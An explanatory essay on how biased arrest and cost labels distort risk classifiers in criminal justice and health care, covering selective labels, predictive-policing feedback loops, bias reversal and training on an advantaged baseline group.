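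*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates racial bias in the COMPAS data and attributes it to bias in arrests, because the estimate agrees with earlier claims about arrests, although it says this agreement isn't conclusive. It also cites the fact that Black people's share of arrests is about twice their share of the population. That figure can't show whether arrests are biased, because victims' descriptions also put Black people's share of violent offenders at about twice their share of the population in 2018. Even The Sentencing Project, a group that campaigns against racial disparities in punishment, accepts that higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher rates of offending for certain violent crimes and, to a lesser extent, for property crimes.

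### Drugs and other offences that police discover

Drug possession has no victim to interview, so researchers ask people about their own drug use. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) combines police records for 2017 to 2019 with the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. It uses the survey to estimate the number of days of marijuana use among Black and White residents of each county, given their age, sex and poverty level. Each group's enforcement rate is its number of recorded incidents divided by its days of use, and the enforcement ratio is the Black rate divided by the White rate. A ratio of 2 means that a day of use by a Black person was twice as likely to end up in police records as a day of use by a White person.

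The ratio was above 2 in 1,494 of 2,083 counties, or 72 percent, and below 0.5 in only 13. Counting only the incidents that led to an arrest made little difference. These ratios are far from the rough equality in the data on violent crime.

One objection is that a day of use can carry a different risk of arrest for different groups. Among male marijuana users aged 18 to 25 who lived above the poverty line, Black users bought on 10 days a month and White users on 7. Of the Black users, 35 percent made the purchase in public, compared with 20 percent of the White users. When Butcher and colleagues replaced days of use with days on which people bought marijuana in public, the number of counties with a ratio above 2 fell from 1,494 to 574, and the number with a ratio below 0.8 rose from 38 to 372. Buying habits therefore seem to explain much of the disparity, but not all of it. Over a longer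 period, the ratio was about 2.5 even among incidents in a home, compared with about 3.5 in the street.

Whether to make this adjustment depends on the question. Testing whether police treat people alike requires comparing people who do the same thing in the same sort of place. But the adjustment should not be made when testing whether an arrest is a fair label for drug use. If two people use drugs equally often, but one is more likely to be caught because he buys on a street corner, their labels will differ even if the police are fair. The larger, unadjusted disparity is therefore the relevant one for a classifier that forecasts drug offences.

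Zilka and colleagues used the same survey to study people who said they had used drugs, sold drugs or driven under the influence. In each case, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than White men to have been arrested. People may hide or exaggerate their offences in self-reports, and the survey leaves out people who are in prison or destitute. But racial differences in honesty would have to be very large to produce a ratio of 2 in most counties. The disparity in marijuana enforcement also grew over the decade, most of all in states that legalised the drug.

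There is less direct evidence on weapons offences. Beck and Blumstein don't extend their argument to weapons or drug offences. They point out that police often carry out stop-and-frisk disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods, and that stops lead to arrests when officers find drugs or weapons. They also estimated that racial differences in arrests account for 88 percent of the racial differences in state imprisonment for murder, but only about half for drugs and weapons. Those percentages start from arrests, so they are evidence about courts and sentences, not about whom police arrest.

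### People who were never released

Even a perfect record of offending would lack labels for the people whom magistrates detained. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) points out that this makes classifiers harder to evaluate, because the people released are not a random sample. The baseline group's labels therefore depend on magistrates' past decisions as well as on the police.

Consider two groups, each with 500 low-risk and 500 high-risk people. If released, police would arrest 10 percent of the low-risk people and 40 percent of the high-risk people, so the arrest rate would be 25 percent in both groups if magistrates released everyone. Suppose instead that magistrates release 90 percent of the low-risk people and 40 percent of the high-risk people in the baseline group, but only 80 and 20 percent in the other. The arrest rate among released people is then 19 percent in the baseline group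 and 16 percent in the other. These rates make both groups look safer than they are, especially the group that magistrates treated more harshly.

A classifier can handle this if its predictors identify the high-risk people, since 40 percent of those the magistrates released still have an arrest, but not if the magistrates relied on something missing from the records, such as what a defendant said at the hearing. The example also gives a reason to choose an advantaged baseline group. Magistrates released 200 of its high-risk people and only 100 of the other group's, so its labels contain more information about the people courts most need to assess.

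In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) tested how much the missing labels matter. They used 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania, labeled by whether the defendant failed to appear in court. Only 0.01 percent of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, because they were already in custody. They tried keeping those labels, changing them all to failures, and dropping the cases, both with and without giving more weight to released defendants who resembled the detained ones. They also tried copying labels from similar defendants whom courts had released. Each method rests on an assumption that nobody can check. The choice of method affected the forecasts, sometimes more than the choice between three types of model.

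The test data could not show which method was right. Among released defendants, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was between 0.10 and 0.11 for nearly every combination of method and model. Detained defendants had no true outcome to compare with the forecasts. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this problem is general, because the data for evaluating a new system come from decisions made under the old one.

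Differences between judges offer a partial solution. New York City assigns bail judges to cases more or less at random, and some release far more defendants than others. If one judge released nearly everyone, the outcomes of her defendants would show the risk for all defendants. No judge is that lenient, so *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) extrapolates from the most lenient ones. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses the same New York data to estimate upper and lower bounds on each race's misconduct rate if judges released everyone, which is more cautious than giving a single estimate. But misconduct in both papers includes rearrest, so these methods can estimate how many detained people police would have arrested, but not how many would have offended without being caught.

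### Which arrest labels are fair enough

Murder arrests have the strongest case for being a fair label between Black and White defendants, because police arrest most known murderers in both groups, at fairly similar rates. But murders are so rare that a classifier would have few cases to learn from. Arrests for robbery and aggravated assault are more practical labels. National comparisons are compatible with equal detection rates for these offences, and much of the gap in the incident data comes from differences between police departments. A developer who uses arrests from a single department can reasonably treat these labels as fair between the two groups, after checking that department's own arrest rates. Simple assault arrests are a more doubtful label. Arrests for drug possession, weapons offences and driving under the influence depend too much on where police look, so the developer will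 need another label or a correction. For Hispanic and White defendants, there is not enough evidence to support a comparison using arrests for any violent offence.

Combining several violent crimes into one label, as developers usually do, can also make arrest rates differ between groups that police treat identically for each crime. Across all the incidents in the 16 states, police made an arrest in 50 percent of aggravated assaults and 24 percent of robberies. Suppose that four fifths of one group's offences are assaults and the rest are robberies, while another group's offences are split evenly between the two. If police arrest both groups at these rates, 45 percent of the first group's offences and 37 percent of the second's will lead to an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues warn that the same problem affects individuals, since a classifier can underestimate the risk from sex offenders because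 police rarely arrest anyone for rape.

Arrests for rape also show that a label can be fair between groups without being accurate. Police arrested similar shares of White and Black offenders, but about three quarters of the offenders they knew about were never arrested, and many victims never went to the police. If the detection rate is equally low for everybody, the labels can still rank people by risk, but they understate that risk. Suppose victims report two in five assaults and police make an arrest in half of those cases, so the detection rate is 20 percent. Someone with a 60 percent chance of committing an assault then has only a 12 percent chance of being arrested for one. A court that detains people whose risk is at least 50 percent would detain this person based on the risk of assault but release them based on the risk of arrest. Dividing every forecast by 0.2 would correct this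 only if everyone had the same chance of being caught, and the figures for Memphis and Nashville show that they don't.

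## How biased labels make a classifier unfair

How far label bias distorts a classifier's forecasts depends on three quantities. Let *p*(x) be the chance that a person with predictors x commits an offence during the follow-up period, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the chance that police arrest someone who has not offended. The chance of an arrest is then

*d* × *p*(x) + *f* × (1 − *p*(x)) = *f* + (*d* − *f*) × *p*(x).

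Given enough data, a good classifier trained on arrests returns this number. It equals *p*(x) for everyone only if police arrest every offender and nobody else. In the invented example below, both groups have the same predictors and the same 20 percent chance of offending.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who offend | 200 | 200 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 25% | 40% |
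| Offenders arrested | 50 | 80 |
| Chance of arrest without an offence (*f*) | 1% | 2% |
| Non-offenders arrested | 8 | 16 |
| Risk the classifier learns | 5.8% | 9.6% |

Group B looks 66 percent more dangerous than group A. A court that detained everyone with a forecast of at least 8 percent would detain all of group B and none of group A. By the same formula, a person in group A would need a 36 percent chance of offending to get the 9.6 percent forecast that a person in group B gets with a 20 percent chance.

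Test data won't reveal the problem, because the test labels come from the same police. In a fresh sample of 1,000 people from each group, police arrest about 58 in group A and 96 in group B, so the forecasts of 5.8 and 9.6 percent look accurate and the classifier is calibrated. A larger sample would only confirm those two figures more precisely. If the developer gave both groups the same forecast, say 7.7 percent, it would appear too high for group A and too low for group B. The correct forecast of 20 percent would appear far too high for both.

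### How little bias it takes to overturn an audit

Researchers who lack the true outcomes can still ask how large the label bias would have to be to change their conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for two criminal justice datasets in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that police arrest no innocent people and that the records capture all reoffending by Black defendants. Some White defendants, however, are "hidden recidivists", who reoffended without being caught. The number of hidden recidivists can also represent how much more reoffending police miss among White defendants than among Black defendants.

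A hidden recidivist appears in the "not arrested" row of the confusion table but belongs in the "arrested" row. Correcting the row doesn't change the column, because the forecast stays the same. The earlier confusion table has 1,000 people and 200 arrests. If 40 of the 800 people with no arrest reoffended, the corrected error rates depend on what the classifier forecast for those 40.

| | As recorded | All 40 had a forecast of arrest | All 40 had a forecast of no arrest |
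|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 16% | 21% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| Arrest forecasts that are wrong | 57% | 43% | 57% |

The same amount of label bias can therefore make a classifier look better or worse than it is. Fogliato and colleagues calculated the extremes.

COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Broward County dispute, passes a standard calibration test on recorded arrests, meaning that once the score is known, race adds no significant information about who will be rearrested. If 4 percent of White defendants were hidden recidivists, who reoffended without being arrested, COMPAS could fail this test, depending on their scores. At 7 percent, it would fail whatever their scores. Since 39 percent of White defendants had a recorded reoffence, police would have missed about 9 percent of White reoffenders in the first case and 15 percent in the second. In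 another test, which compares the races at each of the ten score levels, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to reverse the result.

If the two racial groups in COMPAS really reoffended equally often, hidden recidivists would have to make up 12 percent of White defendants. Under most assumptions about the hidden recidivists' scores, the racial gaps in error rates and in the accuracy of high-risk forecasts would then be larger than the recorded ones.

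Label bias can also make a calibrated score look miscalibrated. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk that White offenders would reoffend. Police had caught 13,552 White reoffenders. The apparent bias could disappear if they had missed another 1,001, or 6.9 percent of the total.

These are extreme cases. The 20 hidden recidivists in the COMPAS data must all be at score level 8, where the racial gap was already largest. When at most a tenth of the reoffenders at any level could be hidden, overturning the audit took 30. The analysis also assumes that White offenders escape arrest more often, which fits the evidence on drug offences but not most of the evidence on violent crime. Still, if a 7 percent difference in detection can overturn an audit, the audit is of little use for drug arrests, where the measured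 disparities are often more than twofold.

### Whether the classifier can tell the groups apart

The classifier in the example gave the two groups different forecasts because it could tell who belonged to which. If it can't, it averages. For a person with predictors x, it learns

5.8% × (chance that the person is in A) + 9.6% × (chance that the person is in B).

If the groups are equal in size and the predictors carry no information about group membership, everyone gets 7.7 percent. If a postal code and a few other facts make it 90 percent likely that someone is in group B, that person gets 9.2 percent, nearly the full penalty.

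Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report an experiment on this effect in medical images. It used eleven combinations of a dataset and a patient characteristic, such as chest X-rays and sex. In each, the experimenters relabelled as healthy a random 25 percent of one group's training images that showed disease. They trained ten classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on correct labels.

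They also measured how well a classifier could identify the patient's group from the image, using the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where it was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that level, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group as the groups became easier to tell apart, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

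Jones and Glocker explain that a classifier that can't separate the groups has to use one rule for both, so the mislabelled group benefits from the other group's correct labels. If the classifier can separate them, it can learn a worse rule for the mislabelled group. This is good evidence because the experimenters controlled the label error and knew the correct labels. It also gives some support to baseline training.

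But the errors in this experiment were only in the labels. The images showed the disease equally well whether or not someone had mislabelled them. Criminal records are different because police activity affects the predictors as well as the labels.

### Biased records as predictors

At the detection rates in the example, five past offences lead to an average of 1.25 recorded arrests for a person in group A and 2.0 for a person in group B, even without counting arrests of innocent people. A classifier that uses prior arrests will treat the person from group B as having the worse history. Removing race from the predictors doesn't help, since the extra arrests are still in the count.

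Perfect outcome labels wouldn't solve this either. Two arrests correspond to eight offences at group A's detection rate but only five at group B's. A classifier trained on both groups without race would learn an average of the two, so it would forecast too little offending for group A and too much for group B. A classifier trained on group A alone would treat two arrests as a sign of eight offences, so it would still forecast too much offending for people in group B. Berk and colleagues' adjustment of Black offenders' predictors is meant to correct this.

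Errors in the predictors and labels can also hide each other. Suppose the person from group A goes on to commit eight more offences and the person from group B five more. At the same detection rates, each can expect two more arrests. A classifier that forecasts two arrests for each will be right about arrests, even though the person from group A commits 60 percent more offences.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that telling a classifier how heavily police patrol each person's neighbourhood, so that it can allow for the difference, can make its forecasts of offending worse. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is therefore less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested for any new offence. A classifier trained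 on arrests may raise its forecast for this person when a forecast of offending should go down.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show this in a simple model in which every variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose neighbourhood has no effect on offending and the other links in the model have a strength of 0.4. Their equations then imply that, among people with the same arrest record, one standard deviation more policing raises expected future arrests by 0.37 standard deviations and lowers expected offending by 0.08.

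They show that, in general, a developer should leave out a predictor if, among people who are alike in every other predictor, it goes up with the label and down with the true outcome, or the reverse. This assumes that the forecast changes linearly with that predictor. More broadly, their formula implies that if the label and the true outcome are on the same scale, adding a predictor helps only if its effect on the true outcome is more than half its effect on the label. In the model above, it is better to leave neighbourhood out until its correlation with offending reaches about 0.38, which is fairly strong. If the errors in the labels are random and unrelated to the predictors, the usual advice to include every predictor still holds.

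Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then applied this to 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One classifier used age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had really reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under different assumptions. The classifier without the district was better at predicting simulated offences when people in heavily policed districts were assumed to offend less than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. The classifier with the district was better when they were assumed to offend sufficiently more. Whether a developer should add a predictor can therefore depend on a judgment about policing, and neither these simulations nor a classifier's accuracy at predicting arrests can show which judgment is right.

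### Health costs as a label for health needs

Medicine offers a better test because researchers can compare the label with something close to the true outcome. Many US health systems use software to choose patients for extra-care programmes for people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) studied a widely used product that forecast each patient's health care costs. Costs are a convenient label for need, but hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because Black patients have less access to care.

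The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically picked out patients with scores above the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at this cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

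In the formula, illness is the true outcome and spending is the label. Black patients, the disadvantaged group here, have the lower detection rate, whereas group B had the higher one. Both groups are harmed because a high forecast brings detention for members of group B but help for patients. A developer therefore needs to know what the forecast is for to tell whom label bias harms.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their rule about predictors on a synthetic version of these data. They trained two classifiers to forecast costs, one with 150 predictors, including past costs, race, sex and age, and one with only the 128 that described current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. However many places the programme had, the smaller classifier selected more of these patients and more Black patients. Past costs help to forecast future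 costs partly because they show who has good access to care.

This example is more convincing than the felony one because the researchers didn't have to invent the true outcome. Diagnoses are imperfect too, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases. But *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* also supports using diagnoses instead of costs. It measures how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the difference in this measure between Black and White patients was 0.47 when the label was total costs, and not significantly different from zero when the label was chronic conditions.

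### When prejudice decides who enters the data

Prejudice against a group can bias the data in ways that make a classifier favour that group, so "bias in, bias out" is an incomplete summary of the problem. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) uses the example of police officers who search pedestrians for contraband. An officer searches people who seem likely enough to be carrying something, judging partly by things that never reach the records, such as how nervous someone looks. A prejudiced officer needs less suspicion to search a Black pedestrian than a White one. Only a search reveals whether the person was carrying contraband.

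Suppose that among both White and Black pedestrians, one third look calm, one third look nervous and one third have a suspicious bulge in their jacket. Their chances of carrying contraband are 5, 20 and 50 percent, respectively, so the average is 25 percent in both groups. Officers search White pedestrians only if they have a bulge, but search Black pedestrians if they have a bulge or look nervous. The records contain race but not behaviour. What the classifier learns then depends on the label and on whose records the developer uses.

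| What the developer trains the classifier to predict | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 50% | 35% |
| Whether officers search the person, using everyone | 33% | 67% |
| Whether officers search the person and find contraband, using everyone | 17% | 23% |

In the first row, the classifier rates Black pedestrians as safer, even though officers were prejudiced against them. The White pedestrians in the data are unusually suspicious, while the Black pedestrians are closer to average. If officers became so prejudiced that they searched every Black pedestrian, the forecast for that group would fall to the correct 25 percent. Rambachan and Roth call this effect bias reversal. In the other two rows, the classifier reproduces the officers' prejudice because the label depends on whom they chose to search.

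Reversal requires several conditions. Outcomes must be missing for people the decision-maker didn't select. The decision-maker must apply a different threshold to one group and know something relevant that isn't in the records. Recorded outcomes must be accurate, which rules out officers who plant evidence or ignore what they find. The classifier must also use race or be able to reconstruct it from other predictors. If it can reconstruct race only partly, the effect can be in either direction. Rambachan and Roth also note that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping, might give different results.

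The same thing can happen when prejudice leads to fewer records instead of more. If managers demand more from Black applicants, the Black employees they hire will be unusually strong, and a classifier trained on employees' performance will favour Black applicants.

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory with records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information missing from the data. To simulate different levels of prejudice, they deleted half of the searches so that Black pedestrians made up between 80 and 95 percent of those that remained. As the simulated prejudice grew, the classifier placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half when it predicted contraband among people searched, and more when it used either of the other two labels. The simulation confirms that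 the mechanism works with realistic data, but it can't measure how prejudiced the real officers were.

A pretrial risk classifier can have both problems at once. If magistrates release only the safest members of a group, the labels make that group look too safe, which is the reversal in the first row. But an undetected offence is also labelled as no offence, just as an unsearched person in the third row is labelled as having no contraband, so the more heavily policed group looks more dangerous. Which effect is larger depends on the court and the police department.

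The search example also shows that an advantaged group doesn't always have better labels. If a developer used searches of White pedestrians as the training baseline, the classifier would forecast a 50 percent chance of contraband for everyone, twice the true rate. Training on searches of Black pedestrians would give a closer forecast of 35 percent. Lenient treatment gives an advantaged group more labels when labels come from releasing people, but fewer when they come from searching people.

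### When forecasts affect where police look

So far, the detection rates have been fixed. They can change if police use forecasts to decide where to patrol, because officers then find more crime in the places they are sent, and those discoveries become new training data.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold patrol software to police departments. In the algorithm, each crime raises the predicted chance of another nearby. Lum and Isaac ran it on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, to choose areas for extra patrols on each day of 2011. For comparison, they estimated drug use across the city from a national health survey and census data.

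Two areas with mostly non-White and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, although the estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have sent extra patrols to Black residents' areas at about twice the rate for White residents. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime took place in those areas.

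The Oakland study shows what the algorithm would do with drug records, not what happened in a city that used it. PredPol told Mic that it didn't forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively, which concedes the main point about the labels. The company's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether software or human analysts chose the patrol areas, The Markup (2021) reported. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts may have had the same bias. Another weakness of the Oakland study is that its estimates of drug use assume people commit drug crimes where they live, as HRDAG's summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), notes.

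*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mathematics with an urn of red and black balls, where each colour stands for an area. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to that area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The proportion of each colour is the system's estimate of how crime is divided between the areas.

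If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols between the areas is equally likely, so chance discoveries in the first few weeks can determine patrols for years. If the officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11 percent chance in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods using the estimates of drug use. The one with more drug use should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but its share rose to 100 percent.

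This extreme result depends on police learning about crime only through patrols. When residents also report crimes, reports from the quieter area add balls to the urn even if no officer goes there. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the distortion without eliminating it, but their formula suggests that the reduction can be large. If reports and discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, the busier Oakland neighbourhood gets about 60 percent of patrols instead of the correct 56.7 percent. Real reports don't match crime rates so neatly, and in their simulation of PredPol's algorithm, runaway feedback remained a problem even with many reports. Still, the loop should be much weaker for robbery or burglary, which victims often report, than for drug possession.

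They also show that the urn can recover the true rates if the system discards more of the discoveries from heavily patrolled areas, as long as officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

Feedback can also affect a baseline group that was a reasonable choice at first. If patrols move away from the areas where its members live, police will discover fewer of their drug and weapons offences each year, and a classifier retrained on the new labels would forecast less and less risk for everyone. Developers who use arrests that depend on patrols therefore need to recheck the baseline group's detection rate each time they retrain the classifier.

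## Training on the advantaged group alone

Berk and Elzarka trained their classifier on White offenders alone and then tested it separately on White and Black offenders. This keeps Black offenders' labels, and any racial differences in what the predictors mean, out of the rule. Berk and colleagues point out that even a postal code would not build racial differences into it, because the classifier would see only the postal codes of White offenders. (It would probably forecast badly for neighbourhoods where few White offenders live.)

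Training on the advantaged group alone does not remove the differences in predictors between groups. In the arraignment data, Black offenders were on average somewhat younger, had more prior arrests for violence, and faced their first adult charge at an earlier age. The classifier treats all three as signs of risk, whether a long record comes from more offending or from more policing.

Baseline training may not change the forecast if policing inflates group B's arrest records and labels by the same proportion. In the earlier example, two prior arrests stood for eight offences in group A and five in group B, but people in both groups could expect two more arrests. A classifier therefore learns the same rule whether it is trained on group A, group B or both. It predicts two further arrests for the person from group B, who could expect only 1.25 under group A's policing.

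### The arraignment experiment

Berk and Elzarka used the records of 300,000 people arraigned in a large metropolitan area between 2007 and June 2015. About two thirds were Black and one third White. After release, 57 percent were not arrested again, 33 percent were arrested for a non-violent crime, and 10 percent were arrested for a violent one. The classifier had to forecast which of these three outcomes each person would have.

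They left out race, gender, education, marital status, juvenile arrests, and arrests for minor offences such as loitering, where police have wide discretion. The remaining predictors were mostly age, age at first adult charge, the current charges, and adult arrests for more serious crimes. They fitted the classifier by gradient boosting, which builds many decision trees in sequence, each fitted mainly to correct the largest errors of the earlier trees, and combines their results. Local officials had provisionally decided to treat all errors as equally serious.

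| Share with a violent arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, whole dataset | 7% | 11% |
| Forecast, pooled training | 12% | 12% |
| Forecast, White-only training | 9% | 16% |
| Forecast, White-only training, Black offenders' prior arrests discounted | 9% | 21% |
| Forecast, White-only training, violent arrests down-weighted | 3% | 5% |

Under pooled training, the two groups got almost identical forecasts. Training on White offenders alone opened a gap of about six points before rounding, to the disadvantage of the people it was meant to help. (The paper's text once calls 9 and 16 percent the actual rates of re-arrest, but its tables show that they are forecasts.)

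But the tie under pooled training looks suspicious. The counts in the two pooled tables give actual violent arrest rates of 10.1 percent for White offenders and 10.4 percent for Black offenders, while the rates in the whole dataset were 7 and 11 percent. The rate in a random half of nearly 100,000 White offenders should not differ from the rate for all of them by three points. Both pooled figures are close to the overall rate of 10 percent, as they would be if each table contained a mixture of the two groups. If so, the tie is not evidence about pooled training, and how much of the gap White-only training created is unknown.

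The evidence for the gap under White-only training is stronger. The counts in those tables give actual rates of 7.3 and 11.3 percent, as they should. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, Berk and Kuchibhotla (2020) also trained a classifier on White offenders from a sample of 300,000 arraignments. They used only two outcomes and treated a missed violent arrest as eight times as serious as a false alarm. Their classifier forecast a violent arrest for 28 percent of White offenders and 41 percent of Black offenders.

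In both experiments, Black offenders were roughly one and a half times as likely as White offenders both to get a violent forecast and to have a violent arrest. The predictors were therefore enough for the classifiers to roughly reproduce the racial gap in recorded arrests, even though no Black offenders' labels were used in training.

White-only training could also widen a gap that pooled training had kept small if prior arrests predict violent arrests less strongly among Black offenders. Suppose that 8 percent of each group have a violent arrest. White offenders average four prior arrests and Black offenders eight, with a standard deviation of four in each group. Each prior arrest adds 1 percentage point to the risk among White offenders but only half a point among Black offenders, perhaps because police arrest them more readily and each arrest is a weaker sign of offending. If the groups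 are equal in size, a pooled linear rule without race adds 0.6 points for each prior arrest, so the average forecast is 6.8 percent for White offenders and 9.2 percent for Black offenders. A rule fitted only to White offenders adds the full point, and the averages become 8 and 12 percent. The gap grows from 2.4 to 4 points because the rule is no longer fitted to the Black offenders' records, which had lowered the weight on prior arrests.

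White-only training can also narrow the gap. This happens if Black offenders' labels show more arrests than a White-trained classifier would forecast from their predictors, as they might if police watch people more closely after release than before.

### Two attempts to close the gap

Berk and Elzarka first tried to correct for over-policing by discounting Black offenders' prior arrests for serious crimes. They kept the White-trained classifier and replaced each count in the Black test data with its square root, so that 4 arrests became 2 and 100 became 10. Violent forecasts rose from 16 to 21 percent, and the share of those forecasts that were wrong rose from 80 to 84 percent. Halving the counts and then changing every 1 to 0 didn't help either.

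When the discount shortened people's records, forecasts of violent arrest rose and forecasts of non-violent arrest fell by about as much. One possible reason is that arrests for property crimes were among the three most important predictors, and having many of them may point towards another property crime rather than violence. The discount also produced cases with an early first charge, serious current charges and an unusually short record, a combination that was probably rare in the training data.

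Berk and Elzarka likewise attribute the failure to giving transformed counts to a classifier trained on untransformed ones. They also suggest that biased prior records may not be the source of the unfairness. But if the mismatch explains the result, the experiment can't show whether the records were biased. A more promising correction would adjust all of a person's predictors together, as optimal transport does.

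In their other attempt, Berk and Elzarka gave violent arrests less weight in the White training data, so that missing one counted as a smaller error, and violent forecasts fell to 3 percent for White offenders and 5 percent for Black offenders. The researchers thought this might be more politically acceptable.

The improvement comes mostly from the classifier making very few violent forecasts. The gap shrank in percentage points, but Black offenders had been 1.6 times as likely as White offenders to receive a violent forecast, and after the change they were twice as likely. Before the change, the classifier identified 28 percent of the Black offenders who were later arrested for a violent crime and 23 percent of the White ones. Afterwards it identified about 9 percent of each.

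Down-weighting also changes the cost ratio. Among Black offenders, the classifier had made about 1.5 false alarms about violence for each violent arrest it missed. After down-weighting, it missed 2.5 violent arrests for each false alarm, which amounts to treating a false alarm as 2.5 times as serious as a missed violent arrest. Officials could defend that choice, but Berk and his co-authors later used a very different ratio, treating a missed violent arrest as eight times as serious as a false alarm. A developer could also down-weight a pooled classifier in the same way, so the smaller gap is not due to baseline training. Berk and Elzarka acknowledge that victims may be harmed as a result, noting that the city had 351 homicides in 2018 and that 92 percent of the victims were Black.

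### Omitting a group with biased labels

The arraignment data contain no correct labels, so they can't show whether White-only training brought the forecasts closer to the truth. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, avoided this problem by treating the labels in existing datasets as correct and then adding errors to them. They used five tabular datasets and two of medical images. They grouped people in two ways in one of the datasets, which gave eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

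To simulate label bias, the researchers changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels in the training data to unfavourable ones. In the COMPAS data, for example, some Black defendants who had not reoffended were relabelled as reoffenders. In the medical datasets, the favourable label is the presence of a disease, because a diagnosis leads to treatment. In other runs, the researchers removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They did not change the test data, and they repeated each experiment ten times.

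The table shows the gap between the groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of people with the favourable label whom the classifier correctly identifies. A gap of 0.17 means this share is 17 percentage points higher in the advantaged group. The figures are for logistic regression, or for neural networks where the data are images.

| Dataset (disadvantaged group) | Original labels | 20% of favourable labels changed | Group omitted from training |
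|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (women) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Census income (unmarried people) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS (Black defendants) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Community crime rates (non-White) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Employment (non-White people) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| German credit (aged 25 or under) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Chest X-rays (women) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Skin conditions (dark skin) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

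In every row, omitting the group leaves a gap no larger than training on its biased labels does. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that when label bias is fairly weak, it may be better to leave a disadvantaged group out of the training data.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Most of the differences between the last two columns are small compared with the variation between runs. Only the improvement for unmarried people, 0.13, was clearly larger than its standard deviation of 0.06. The paper is also slightly inconsistent. Its summary of these comparisons lists COMPAS and the chest X-rays as exceptions, where omission widened the gap by 0.02 and 0.03, but the separate results used in the table imply that omission narrowed the gap by 0.05 and 0.03.

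The harm that false labels did to the disadvantaged group depended on how well the other predictors served as proxies for group membership. Like Jones and Glocker, Ceccon and colleagues measured how well a classifier could identify someone's group from those predictors. The AUC was above 0.9 for both census income groupings, the crime data and the chest X-rays, but only about 0.7 for COMPAS and employment. When they changed all of the favourable labels, the gap for women in the income data rose to 0.55, while the classifier still found about 60 percent of high-earning men. Jones and Glocker found the same pattern in medical images.

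With weak proxies, the harm extends to both groups. In the COMPAS data, the same change left the gap nearly unchanged at 0.15 but lowered the true positive rate from 68 to 7 percent for Black defendants and from 85 to 22 percent for White defendants. Leaving out mislabelled records can therefore protect both groups, and an audit that measures only the gap may not show this benefit.

The COMPAS results also show that White-only training doesn't always make prediction parity worse. With logistic regression, leaving out Black defendants reduced the racial gap in favourable forecasts from 26 to 25 percentage points. With two other types of classifier, the gap fell from 21 to 17 points and from 26 to 22. These changes are small, but all are in the opposite direction to the one Berk and Elzarka reported.

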